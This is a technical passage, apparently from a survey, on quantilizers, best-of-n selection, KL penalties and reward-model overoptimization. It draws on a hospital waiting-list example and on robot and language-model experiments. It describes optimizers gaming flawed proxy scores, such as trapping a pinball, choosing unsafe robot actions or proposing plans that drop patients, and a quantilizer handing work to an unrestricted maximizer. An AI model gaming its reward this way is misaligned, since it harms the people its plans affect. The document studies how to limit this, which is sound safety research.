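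Many learning algorithms combine imitation and optimization in a different way, by maximising a weighted sum of the two. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that this can lose the guarantee altogether. Suppose the hospital's system maximises

$$s(x) + \lambda \ln P(x),$$

where the second term rewards typical plans and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If the purge scores 10, transfers 3 and sessions 2, then with $\lambda = 2$ the sums come to about 0.8, 1.1 and 1.0. The system proposes transfers every time.

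The system can make a specific plan far more likely even though transfers in general, which are already common, become only 2.6 times as likely as before. A real plan is a document that names hospitals, dates and groups of patients, and managers might write that exact document once in a billion attempts. A system that proposes it every time makes it a billion times as likely. If the flaw lies in that version's choice of hospitals, the system will repeat it every time. The factor grows as plans become more detailed, and it has no upper limit.

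The problem comes from choosing a single plan. If the system is instead penalized for the KL divergence of its whole output distribution from $P$, its best strategy is to choose at random, with probabilities proportional to $P(x)\,e^{s(x)/\lambda}$. Its amplification factor is then finite as long as the scores have an upper limit.

### One catastrophic plan in 100,000

Suppose one in 100,000 plans by hospital managers has a catastrophic hidden flaw, such as a change to the referral software that drops some cancer patients. Dropping patients shortens the waiting list, so suppose also that every flawed plan scores in the top 0.1%.

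The table below compares three settings of $q$, with benefits taken from the same forecasts as before. The last column subtracts the expected loss from catastrophes, counting each one as adding 200 weeks to the average wait.

| Fraction $q$ | Chance of drawing a flawed plan | Average benefit of a sound plan (weeks) | Average benefit after catastrophes (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
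| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Moving from the top 10% to the top 0.1% nearly doubles the benefit of a sound plan but makes a catastrophe 100 times as likely. Of the three settings, $q = 0.01$ is best here. If a catastrophe were ten times worse, only $q = 0.1$ would still do more good than harm.

At these settings, the flawed plans all fall within the top fraction $q$, so their probability rises by the full factor of $1/q$, which is the worst case. If they scored no better than other plans, quantilizing would not make them more likely.

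Below $q = 0.001$, the chance of drawing a flawed plan depends on where the flawed plans rank within the top 0.1%. If they are at the very top, the chance is 1 in 10 at $q = 0.0001$, and at $q = 0.00001$ the system draws one every time. If they are near the bottom of the top 0.1%, a smaller $q$ would exclude them. The designer can't tell from the scores which is true.

### What the score is allowed to miss

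So far, the hidden part of a plan's value could only make the plan worse. Carey drops this assumption. In Carey's *robust reward problem*, the true value of a plan is its score plus a hidden value $h(x)$, which can be positive or negative. The designer does not know $h$ but assumes that people's plans are adequate, meaning that their average hidden value is at least $-k$ for some known $k$. People may leave something out of the score, as long as they get it roughly right in practice.

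The aim is to find the strategy with the highest guaranteed true value, whatever $h$ turns out to be. The best strategy depends on how good or bad the hidden value can be.

Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the hidden value can be arbitrarily bad but never better than some limit $c$. The expected true value is then at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[s] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

The proof applies the earlier inequality to $c - h(x)$, which counts as a harm because it is never negative. It averages at most $c + k$ over people's plans, and therefore at most $(c + k)/q$ over the quantilizer's. Rearranging gives the result.

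The guarantee weakens quickly as $c$ grows. Suppose $k$ is 0.1 weeks and $q$ is 0.1. If plans have no hidden benefits, the hospital loses at most one week compared with the score. If they can have hidden benefits worth up to one week ($c = 1$), it can lose as much as ten. Small hidden benefits in most of the managers' plans could offset the harm from a few terrible plans in the average, and the quantilizer may pick those.

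The right fraction depends on how much the plans' scores vary and on $k$. If all plans have nearly the same score, imitation is best, because selecting for a higher score gains little and multiplies the hidden costs. If $k$ is zero and there are no hidden benefits, no plan that people might write can have a hidden cost, so the system can safely take the best-scoring of these plans.

Quantilizing loses its advantage if the harm is limited but the benefit isn't. Suppose the hospital can reverse any plan before it does more than one week of hidden harm, and the best plan has a forecast benefit of 5.4 weeks. Choosing that plan guarantees at least 4.4 weeks. The top 10% of plans have an average forecast of about 2.5 weeks, so a quantilizer guarantees only about 1.5. Knowing that people's plans are adequate doesn't raise the quantilizer's guarantee, because every plan in the top 10% could do a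 week's harm while large hidden benefits among the low-scoring plans keep the overall average up. Either maximising the score or imitating people gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers, and no mixture of the two beats the better one.

If hidden value has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Any other strategy makes at least one plan more likely and another less likely. The first could have an enormous hidden harm and the second an enormous hidden benefit, which cancel out when people choose the plans at their usual rates. For example, extra sessions might have a large unmeasured benefit because junior surgeons learn from them. The 0.1-quantilizer never proposes extra sessions, so it would lose that benefit and make the purge ten times as likely.

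It seems reasonable to assume that plans for a narrow task have limited hidden benefits. A plan for booking operating theatres, for example, is unlikely to do great unnoticed good, though it could do great unnoticed harm. The assumption is much less plausible for plans with far-reaching consequences, where even everyday decisions may turn out very well or very badly in the long run. Taylor had already found, and MIRI acknowledges, that quantilizers perform poorly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. But quantilizers can still do well without a guarantee. In Carey's three simulated tasks, they beat full optimizers even where the theory gave no guarantee.

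The best strategy also depends on how the designer measures the score's errors. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes an agent that believes its score is a corrupted version of the true value and plans for the worst case. If all it knows is that the average size of the error over the base distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, its guaranteed value is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[s] - \varepsilon A,$$

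where $A$ is the amplification factor. The agent in effect pays a price of $\varepsilon$ for each unit of amplification, and it does best by quantilizing.

An agent that can also limit the average squared error can choose more aggressively, because very large errors must then be rarer. It should boost each plan in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, so a plan three weeks above the cut-off gets three times the boost of a plan one week above it. If the agent knows that no error on any human-like plan exceeds $\varepsilon$, it should take the best-scoring plan that people might write. The case for a flat cut-off and an even draw therefore depends on the possibility of rare but enormous errors, such as hidden flaws.

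### Plans built one step at a time

A system that writes long plans may choose them in stages and quantilize each stage separately. Each stage can make a choice up to $1/q$ times as likely as in the base distribution, and these factors multiply, so a plan with $n$ stages can be up to $(1/q)^n$ times as likely. With five stages at $q = 0.1$, the limit is a factor of 100,000, which is enough to make a catastrophe certain if it has a one-in-100,000 chance under the base distribution.

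The hospital could reach such a catastrophe through five ordinary-looking decisions. It might adopt rules such as removing patients who miss one appointment, then those who don't answer a letter within a week, then those whose referral form is incomplete. Suppose one manager in ten would adopt each rule, independently of the others, and each rule scores best at its stage because it shortens the list. A 0.1-quantilizer choosing at each stage would adopt all five, though only one manager in 100,000 would do so. Together the rules may remove most of the people who need treatment.

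Quantilizing whole plans avoids this. The system drafts complete five-stage plans, ranks them by total score and draws one from the top 10%. The plan with all five rules then comes up at most once in 10,000 draws.

For the same worst-case risk, choosing among whole plans produces a higher expected score than choosing stage by stage. Suppose the five stages contribute independently to the total score, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of one point. Quantilizing each stage at 0.1 raises the expected total by 8.8 points, compared with 3.9 points for quantilizing whole plans at 0.1, but its worst-case risk is 10,000 times as high. To keep its overall risk factor at ten, the same as for whole plans, the stage-by-stage version would have to draw from the top 63% at every stage, which would raise the expected total by only 3.0 points.

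The multiplication matters only if the harm comes from the combination of choices. If each stage causes separate harm and the total is the sum, quantilizing every stage at $q$ still keeps the total to at most $1/q$ times the human level. Many everyday harms probably add up roughly this way. For example, a badly planned clinic in March and another in June waste about twice as much staff time as one.

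This assumption can be badly wrong. In an extreme example, a program buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and runs the record as software once it has a million digits. A certain sequence of trades would launch a hostile AI, even though random trading would make each individual trade half the time. Someone who added up the harm minute by minute would conclude that this sequence was at most twice as harmful as random trading.

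*Quantilal control* is a compromise between these two views. It applies to a planner that moves among a finite number of situations, with known probabilities of getting from one to another and a known reward in each. The planner assumes that each situation $i$ may also carry a hidden penalty. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z_\pi}[R] - \eta \max_i \frac{Z_\pi(i)}{Z_\sigma(i)}.$$

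Here $R$ is the reward, and $Z_\pi(i)$ is the share of time the planner spends in situation $i$, with later periods counting for less. $Z_\sigma(i)$ is the same share under people's usual policy $\sigma$, and $\eta$ is the largest average hidden penalty people might be incurring. The fraction is an amplification factor for time spent in a situation rather than for a whole plan. If a hospital normally has no theatre free for emergencies 2% of the time, a planner limited to a factor of five would let this happen at most 10% of the time.

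Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proves that a computer can find such a policy exactly, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, if the weight on later periods shrinks by a constant factor each period. The resulting policy depends only on the current situation, not on how the planner got there, but it generally has to be randomized.

The assumption about harm is that each situation has its own amount and that these amounts add up over time. Whether this is safe depends on how the designer describes a situation. If the description includes which removal rules are in force, people almost never reach the situation with all five, and the planner is penalized heavily for spending time there. If it includes only the current decision, adopting a removal rule looks like something managers do 10% of the time, and a planner with a factor of ten can do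 it at every opportunity. For the share-trading program, the description would have to include the whole record of a million digits, and there are far too many possible records for any computer to handle, even with an efficient algorithm.

### Whether a quantilizer would build a maximiser

A satisficer may hand its job to a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would rarely do this, even when it would improve the score, because people rarely would and the step is therefore unlikely under the base distribution. For instance, if one manager in 100,000 would give an unrestricted maximizer control of all bookings, a 0.1-quantilizer would propose this in at most one of every 10,000 plans on average.

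This protection depends on people's reluctance to delegate. It works well against a system that rewrites its own method of choosing, because people can't do anything comparable, so human-like plans would hardly ever include it. It works less well against building or buying an optimizer, which people might do themselves. Hospitals already use scheduling software, and if one manager in ten would hand the bookings to an AI agent with instructions to minimise the list, a 0.1-quantilizer could do it every time.

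Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. Suppose 2% of managers' plans include an automated planner, and half of those planners have no limit on how hard they search. Plans with an unlimited planner probably have shorter predicted waits, so they score higher. If they all make the top 10%, the quantilizer proposes an unlimited planner 10% of the time, up from 1%. MIRI's point and this objection are both correct, because the base distribution restrains delegation, but plans with unlimited successors still score higher.

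There is also a more general argument that randomness can't last in a capable agent. An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to randomise between a better option and a worse one, so if it could modify itself, it would remove the random draw. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* argues that this holds only if the agent takes its utility function at face value. If the agent believes that the function is corrupted in some unknown way and plans for the worst case, any single choice might be where the corruption is concentrated. Randomising is then the best policy by the agent's own standards, so it has a reason to keep the random draw.

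The same work proves that such an agent can remain consistent over time if it updates its goal by a particular rule after each observation. Judged from the beginning, following the updated goal is always at least as good as switching to any other, so the agent gains nothing by turning itself into an ordinary maximiser.

The rule is awkward to apply, however, because the agent has to know what it would have done in circumstances that never arose. Suppose the hospital's planner wants to guard against neglecting urgent patients and against exhausting the staff, without knowing which matters more. It makes one policy for a mild winter and one for a flu epidemic. If its epidemic policy protects urgent patients very well, it can concentrate on the staff in a mild winter. So when a mild winter arrives, the right decision depends on what the planner would have done in an epidemic. The theorem also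 applies only to an agent that has this kind of goal. A program that draws 1,000 plans and picks one of the top 100 has no such goal, so the proof doesn't cover what the plan it picks will build.

### A maximiser that can choose only a few bits

Another objection is that a quantilizer is just a maximiser limited to short answers. According to this argument, a quantilizer with fraction $q$ performs about as well as a maximiser that has to specify its plan in $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is about 3.3 bits for $q = 0.1$, 6.6 for $q = 0.01$ and 20 for $q = 10^{-6}$. Restricting a powerful AI's output is an old idea that many researchers consider inadequate, so if the two are equivalent, quantilizing should be inadequate too.

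Suppose a program generates a long, fixed list of plans that resembles random draws from the base distribution. To find a plan in the top thousandth, a maximiser has to look at roughly the first thousand entries, and it can report the plan's position in about ten bits. So a maximiser with about ten bits can do as well as a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$. Conversely, if random plans sometimes amount to following a short set of instructions, any particular ten-bit set will appear about once in every thousand plans. The best set is then common enough that a quantilizer with a similar $q$ will do at least as well as the maximiser. Both steps are accurate only up to a constant number of extra bits.

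The number of bits does measure the quantilizer's optimization strength. Leaving aside ties at the cut-off, the KL divergence between its output and the base distribution is exactly $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. But the claimed equivalence concerns how well the two systems score, not how safe they are, and it fails in several ways when safety matters.

Each extra bit in the constant doubles the amplification factor, so ten extra bits multiply the permitted risk by about a thousand.

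If its list is fixed, the maximiser also chooses the same plan every time. If that plan has a hidden flaw, the system always proposes it, however rarely a person would have written it. A quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ proposes a plan that a person would write once in a billion times at most once in a million times. The maximiser could get a similar limit by drawing a new list of 1,000 plans for every decision, but the protection would then come from the random list rather than the shortness of the answer.

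The base distribution matters even more. The second half of the argument assumes that plans are random strings of instructions, almost all of which are useless. A robot that moves its joints at random just twitches, so a quantilizer would need an extremely small $q$ to make coffee with it, and with so much selection it might find something dangerous instead. If people operate the robot by remote control and succeed half the time, sampling from the top quarter of their attempts is enough to make coffee reliably. That is two bits of selection, so the system can only pick among things that people do fairly often.

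## How much selection helps before it harms

Few working systems use an exact quantilizer. Developers who want better output from a language model usually draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or they train the model to score well while penalizing it for departing from its original behavior. Both methods limit selection much as a quantilizer does, and researchers have measured what happens as the selection gets stronger.

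### Best-of-n and its relatives

*Best-of-n* draws $n$ plans from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy score. To see how far this moves the output, let $u$ be a plan's score percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ plans falls below $u$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $u^n$. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a plan at percentile $u$ by

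$$n\,u^{n-1}.$$

This factor is largest at the very top of the ranking, where it equals $n$. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ therefore have the same worst-case increase in hidden harm, though they spread the added probability differently across plans.

| Method | Largest amplification | Average score percentile | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of a plan from outside the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
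| Best-of-100 | 100 | 99.0 | 3.6 | 37% |
| 1% quantilizer | 100 | 99.5 | 4.6 | 0% |

Best-of-n has an average percentile of $n/(n+1)$ and a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The quantilizer gets a higher average score because it never returns a plan from below its cut-off, whereas 37% of best-of-100 batches contain no plan from the top 1%. Best-of-100 moves the output less on average. The choice hardly matters for flaws at the very top of the ranking, because if flawed plans fill the top 0.01% of scores, either method returns one about 1% of the time.

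*Soft best-of-n* also draws $n$ plans, but it picks among them at random, with better odds for higher scores:

$$\Pr(\text{pick } x_i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda s(x_j)}}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ every draft is equally likely to be chosen, and as $\lambda$ grows soft selection approaches ordinary best-of-n. Suppose a batch contains one plan for extra sessions, one for transfers and one for a purge, with scores of 2, 3 and 10. The system picks the purge 95% of the time at $\lambda = 0.5$ and still 51% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$. Best-of-n and quantilizers use only the ranking, but soft selection also depends on the gaps between scores, so a wildly overrated plan keeps most of its advantage unless $\lambda$ is very small. Softening does help when $n$ is large. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves for a softmax rule of this kind that the average overrating of the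 chosen answer levels off as $n$ grows, while under best-of-n it keeps rising.

Developers can also build the selection into the model through training. In the standard method, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training adjusts the language model to maximise

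$$\mathbb{E}_Q[s(x)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P).$$

Here $P$ is the model before this stage, and $\tau$ is the penalty per nat of divergence. The ideal solution is the random choice with exponential weights described earlier. Sampling from it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation of a text, so training only approximates it.

Best-of-n comes close to the same ideal without training. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose a variant called Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers each time and keeps the best. If an answer's score is its percentile, the variant's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest that could give the same average score. A developer can then adjust the strength of selection by changing one number, instead of training a new model for each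 setting.

### Early tests of quantilizers

The first experiments used small simulated worlds. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues put agents on a grid with one faulty tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. One to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles 0.1. An ordinary learning agent settled on the faulty tile. A quantilizing agent explored the grid, picked a random tile from those whose displayed reward reached a threshold, and stayed on it.

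With four goal tiles, the ordinary agent earned a true reward of 0.009 per step, an agent that chose actions by a softmax rule earned 0.11, and the quantilizing agent earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its threshold. The results varied widely between runs because an agent that happened to pick the faulty tile stayed on it.

Everitt and colleagues also explain why adding randomness is not enough by itself. If one action leads to a good state and 99 actions lead to a faulty state with a slightly higher displayed reward, a softmax rule over actions ends up in the faulty state almost every time. An agent that picks at random between the two states ends up in the faulty one only half the time.

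If high rewards are common enough, the best threshold is $1 - \sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the share of states that are faulty. With that threshold, the agent earns at least $(1-\sqrt{c})^2$ of the maximum reward, or 94% when one state in 1,000 is faulty. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for the grid. But high rewards are rare when the grid has a single goal tile, and the agent then earned only 0.05 with that threshold, compared with 0.38 with a threshold of 0.2. A designer who uses the formula therefore needs to know how common both high rewards and faulty states are.

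The three simulated tasks in Carey's study were games, each with a misleading proxy score, and the quantilizers learned them from people's recorded play:

- In Mountain Car, the goal was to reach the finish quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right. The optimizer parked on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot was supposed to travel forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward. The optimizer leaned until it fell over.
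- In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, but the designer did not want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely. The optimizer trapped it.

The quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring recordings. They beat the optimizers, but plain imitation was much harder to beat. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of recordings clearly beat imitation in Hopper, where the runs with the most forward lean also tended to be good runs. Larger fractions gave little improvement there, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two, Video Pinball, was the only game in which the theory guaranteed the quantilizer's performance, so the guarantee was a poor guide to where selection would help. These systems also learned from only a few hundred to a few thousand recordings and copied them imperfectly.

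### Finding the peak

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimized a language model's answers against imperfect "proxy" reward models and used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. As selection grew stronger, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They plotted both scores against the square root of the KL divergence.

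The hospital example produces the same curve. One plan in 10,000 has a flaw that adds 20 weeks to its forecast benefit. Suppose such a plan actually lengthens the average wait by 50 weeks. Best-of-10 then shortens the wait by 1.0 weeks on average compared with an ordinary plan, and best-of-50 shortens it by 1.3 weeks. Best-of-1,000 lengthens it by 2.7 weeks, because about one batch in ten contains a flawed plan, which is always chosen. The forecast for the chosen plan keeps improving as the batch grows.

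Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove that curves of this kind have a single turning point. Let $v(u)$ be the average true value of plans at score percentile $u$. The average true value under best-of-n is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 v(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\, du.$$

Their theorem covers best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and similar families in which stronger selection steadily shifts probability towards higher scores. As selection strengthens in these families, true value can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The slope of $v$ at the two ends of the score scale determines which pattern occurs. If $v$ increases with score at the bottom of the scale and decreases at the top, true value rises to a peak and then falls. They call this peak the *hacking threshold*.

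The theorem as stated covers any bounded true value $v$, which is too general. Suppose plans are useful between the 50th and 99th percentiles, useless from there to the 99.99th, and useful again above that. The chance of getting a useful plan is about 90% with ten drafts, 6% with 500 and nearly 100% with 100,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The theorem holds if $v$ itself changes direction at most once. That seems plausible when the score is reasonable for ordinary plans and misleading for extreme ones, but nobody can confirm it from ordinary plans alone.

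At the hacking threshold, a slightly larger $n$ neither raises nor lowers the average true value. Setting the derivative of $f$ to zero gives the condition

$$\int_0^1 v(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

For soft best-of-n, the equivalent condition is that score and true value are no longer correlated among the plans that the method selects. An algorithm called HedgeTune finds the threshold as follows:

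1. The designer collects a sample of outputs and records both the proxy score and the true value of each.
2. The algorithm replaces each proxy score with its percentile in the sample.
3. It estimates the integral above for a trial value of $n$.
4. It adjusts $n$ until the estimate reaches zero, and rounds to a whole number.

The designer runs HedgeTune only once and doesn't need the model's probabilities, but does need true values. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as a judge, either of which would take too much compute to run on every answer.

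In one of their tests, a small language model wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt, and the researchers made the proxy wrong only for the top-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. Even when this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\lambda$ produced about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once $n$ reached roughly 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning $\lambda$ again recovered the peak true reward. When the proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the proxy score.

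These samples were large enough to contain the errors that mattered. If a flaw occurs in one of every 10,000 plans, a hospital that checked 1,000 plans by hand would have only about a 10% chance of finding it. If the hospital missed it, HedgeTune would recommend a much larger $n$ than is safe.

### Robots that choose among candidate actions

The experiments with robots measure harm as well as performance. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-n on 60 simulated tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching nearby obstacles or a person's hand. A trained model proposed between 1 and 75 short sequences of arm movements. A verifier simulated each sequence five steps ahead and scored it, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence and then chose again.

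The researchers gave the verifier one of three controlled errors. They added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, or made it respond too strongly. They could also rescore every chosen action in the accurate simulator, which let them separate the verifier's mistakes from the model's.

Averaged over all 60 tasks and all three verifier errors, more candidates helped a little. Going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect verifier, safe completion rose to 49.8% and violations fell to 4.5%. The verifier errors therefore removed about half of the possible gain in safe completion and four-fifths of the possible reduction in violations.

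On some tasks the damage was severe. These are the worst cases, which the researchers picked out after seeing the results:

| Tasks and verifier error | Candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tasks near people, arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can, noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
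| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

The rows for the soda can and the banana come from only ten episodes per setting. When the researchers ran 18 repetitions of the tasks near people, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%, but the reversal on the obstacle tasks was weaker with more runs.

Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways a robot can choose an unsafe action. Sometimes the verifier predicts the violation but scores the action's progress highly enough to outweigh it. A designer can prevent this by rejecting every action with a predicted violation. In a *missed unsafe choice*, the verifier wrongly predicts no violation, so this filter lets the action through.

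The researchers took the saved decisions from 400 episodes with noisy positions and applied the filter to the first 5 candidates, then to more of them. The number of unsafe choices the filter missed rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this increase may be less worrying, because the count excludes the 268 decisions in which the filter rejected all of the first 5 candidates. But missed choices also roughly tripled in separate tests with the other two errors, from 17 to 50 when the arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. A larger search finds more unsafe actions that the verifier wrongly predicts are safe, and no rule that relies on the same predictions can remove them.

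Soft selection brought modest improvements. With 75 candidates and a well-chosen setting, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong, and from 44.5% to 45.8% when positions were noisy. Violations fell by 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The best setting depended on the type of error, and each figure has a margin of error of about three points. Two of these results are higher than the 49.8% that the perfect verifier achieved with hard selection. This suggests that even an accurate five-step simulation is only a proxy for finishing the task safely, and that always choosing the top-scoring candidate does some harm.

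Refitting the weights on safety and progress worked well on the hardest tasks near people, where safe completion with 75 candidates rose to 86%. Across all the test tasks, however, refitting made little difference when the arm was too strong and made results worse when the arm was too weak. With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations increased.

A learned score can fail more completely. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), a simulated arm had to open a drawer. A controller trained to copy demonstrations opened it in 10 out of 10 runs. The researchers then added a planner, which generated 256 variations on the controller's next moves and favoured those that a reward model rated highly. The reward model had learned from one researcher's judgments of 300 pairs of clips. When the researcher expressed a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6%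 of the time. The arm opened the drawer every time with the gentlest search, but failed in all 20 runs at each harder setting.

Searching with the true reward raised the return from 898 to 1,090, so the planner itself worked. The reward model was accurate on clips like those it was trained on, but not on the variations that the planner selected. Increasing the simulated labels to 2,000 made harder search safe on the drawer task, but on the plate-sliding task harder search still cut the return from 977 to 319. Plain best-of-n fared no better than the more elaborate planner. With a verifier trained on 500 simulated comparisons, it did worse than a single noisy action from $n = 16$ onwards.

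### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

Another way to improve best-of-n is to lower the score of answers that the reward model is likely to have misjudged. Researchers call this *pessimism*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first establish what any method could achieve. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical size of the reward model's error on ordinary answers, measured as the root of the average squared error. Suppose the designer wants to match some ideal way of answering, and $C$ is the average factor by which it amplifies its own answers relative to the base distribution. Whatever selection method the designer uses, there are cases in which it falls short by at least

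$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With an error of 0.1 and $C = 100$, the shortfall is 0.25. Only a better reward model, or a base distribution that produces good answers more often, can reduce it, so adding computing power does not help.

Best-of-n can come close to this limit if the designer picks the right $n$, but it provably gets worse once $n$ is too large. Huang and colleagues' pessimistic alternative draws many answers and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score. It penalises the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average squared amplification factor minus one and therefore rises much faster than KL divergence when a few answers become far more likely. Unlike best-of-n, this method does not eventually get worse as it draws more answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while the pessimistic method's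 accuracy rose and levelled off.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative, because it restrains all unusual answers alike, including good ones. They lower the score of each answer separately:

$$s_{\text{cautious}}(x) = s(x) - \lambda\,\lVert g(x) - h(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, and $g(x)$ is a second network's prediction of it. The second network learns only from typical answers, so it predicts poorly when an answer is strange.

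With 512 candidates, the penalty raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 71.5% to 81.1%. The researchers then used the same network, without retraining it, on two other sets of questions. On the less familiar set, a collection of varied reasoning problems, the reward model alone picked the right answer from 512 candidates only 1.7% of the time. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer gave 22.1%, so the reward model's score did more harm than good on these unfamiliar questions. A penalty on unusual answers also can't catch a flaw in an answer that looks typical, such as a common hospital waiting-list rule that quietly drops patients.

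### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty limits the average change in the output, so it can fail to prevent very rare errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the score's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases.

Suppose the probability that a forecast overrates a plan by more than $t$ weeks is $1/t^3$. One plan in a billion is then overrated by more than 1,000 weeks. If a system proposes such plans 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least 10 weeks, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Proposing plans overrated by more than a million weeks once in 100,000 times also adds at least 10 weeks, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. By proposing even more overrated plans even more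 rarely, the system can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The patients gain almost nothing, because nearly all its plans are the same as before.

A cap on the amplification factor blocks this construction. The first system makes its chosen plans 10 million times as likely as people do, and the second makes them 10 trillion times as likely. With a cap of 100, a one-in-a-billion plan can appear at most once in 10 million proposals, and it changes the average score by less than a thousandth of a week. Quantilizers and best-of-n have such a cap, but training with a KL penalty has one only if the designer also limits the score.

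The cap doesn't make strong selection useful, though. Kwa and colleagues also study a system that picks at random among plans whose score exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the plans it picks approach average true value as the threshold rises, because the highest scores come almost entirely from forecasting errors.

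The results are much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. As the penalty weakens, true value can then rise without limit, provided that the base distribution contains arbitrarily good plans. Independence matters as well as light tails. Suppose the forecasts are perfect for very good and very bad plans but noisy for ordinary ones. The errors may be light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, yet a hard enough search will return ordinary plans whose forecasts happen to be too high.

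Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, which suggests light tails. They also used an optimization method to look for strings with extreme scores. If a model produced the best of these strings 1% of the time, it would gain only about 0.02 in reward for about 13 nats of KL divergence.

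These results are reassuring about the particular construction, but they do not explain why strong selection lowered the true score in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. That would not have happened if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think errors and quality are most likely related, because the features that wrongly raise a reward model's score also make answers worse. They also could not rule out extreme scores among the more than $10^{2000}$ strings they did not search. Light tails in the reward model are therefore weak evidence that a KL penalty is enough.

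### Setting the strength

A designer who can measure true value on a representative sample can search directly for the selection strength at which it peaks, as HedgeTune does. Otherwise, the designer has to choose the strength based on how large the score's errors might be.

Bakshi and Bose derive a rule for a planner that knows only the spread of those errors among its current candidates. Let $w_i$ be the weight that selection gives to candidate $i$, relative to an equal share, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the errors. The true gain from selection is at least

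$$\text{predicted gain} - \sigma\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (w_i - 1)^2}.$$

For best-of-n, the square root is $\sqrt{n-1}$. In the hospital example, the best of 100 plans has a forecast 3.5 weeks better than average, and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of one week. In the worst case, nearly all the error falls on the chosen plan and overrates it by 9.9 weeks, so the plan could be 6.4 weeks worse than average. The average outcome is a gain of 1.8 weeks, so the guarantee is quite pessimistic.

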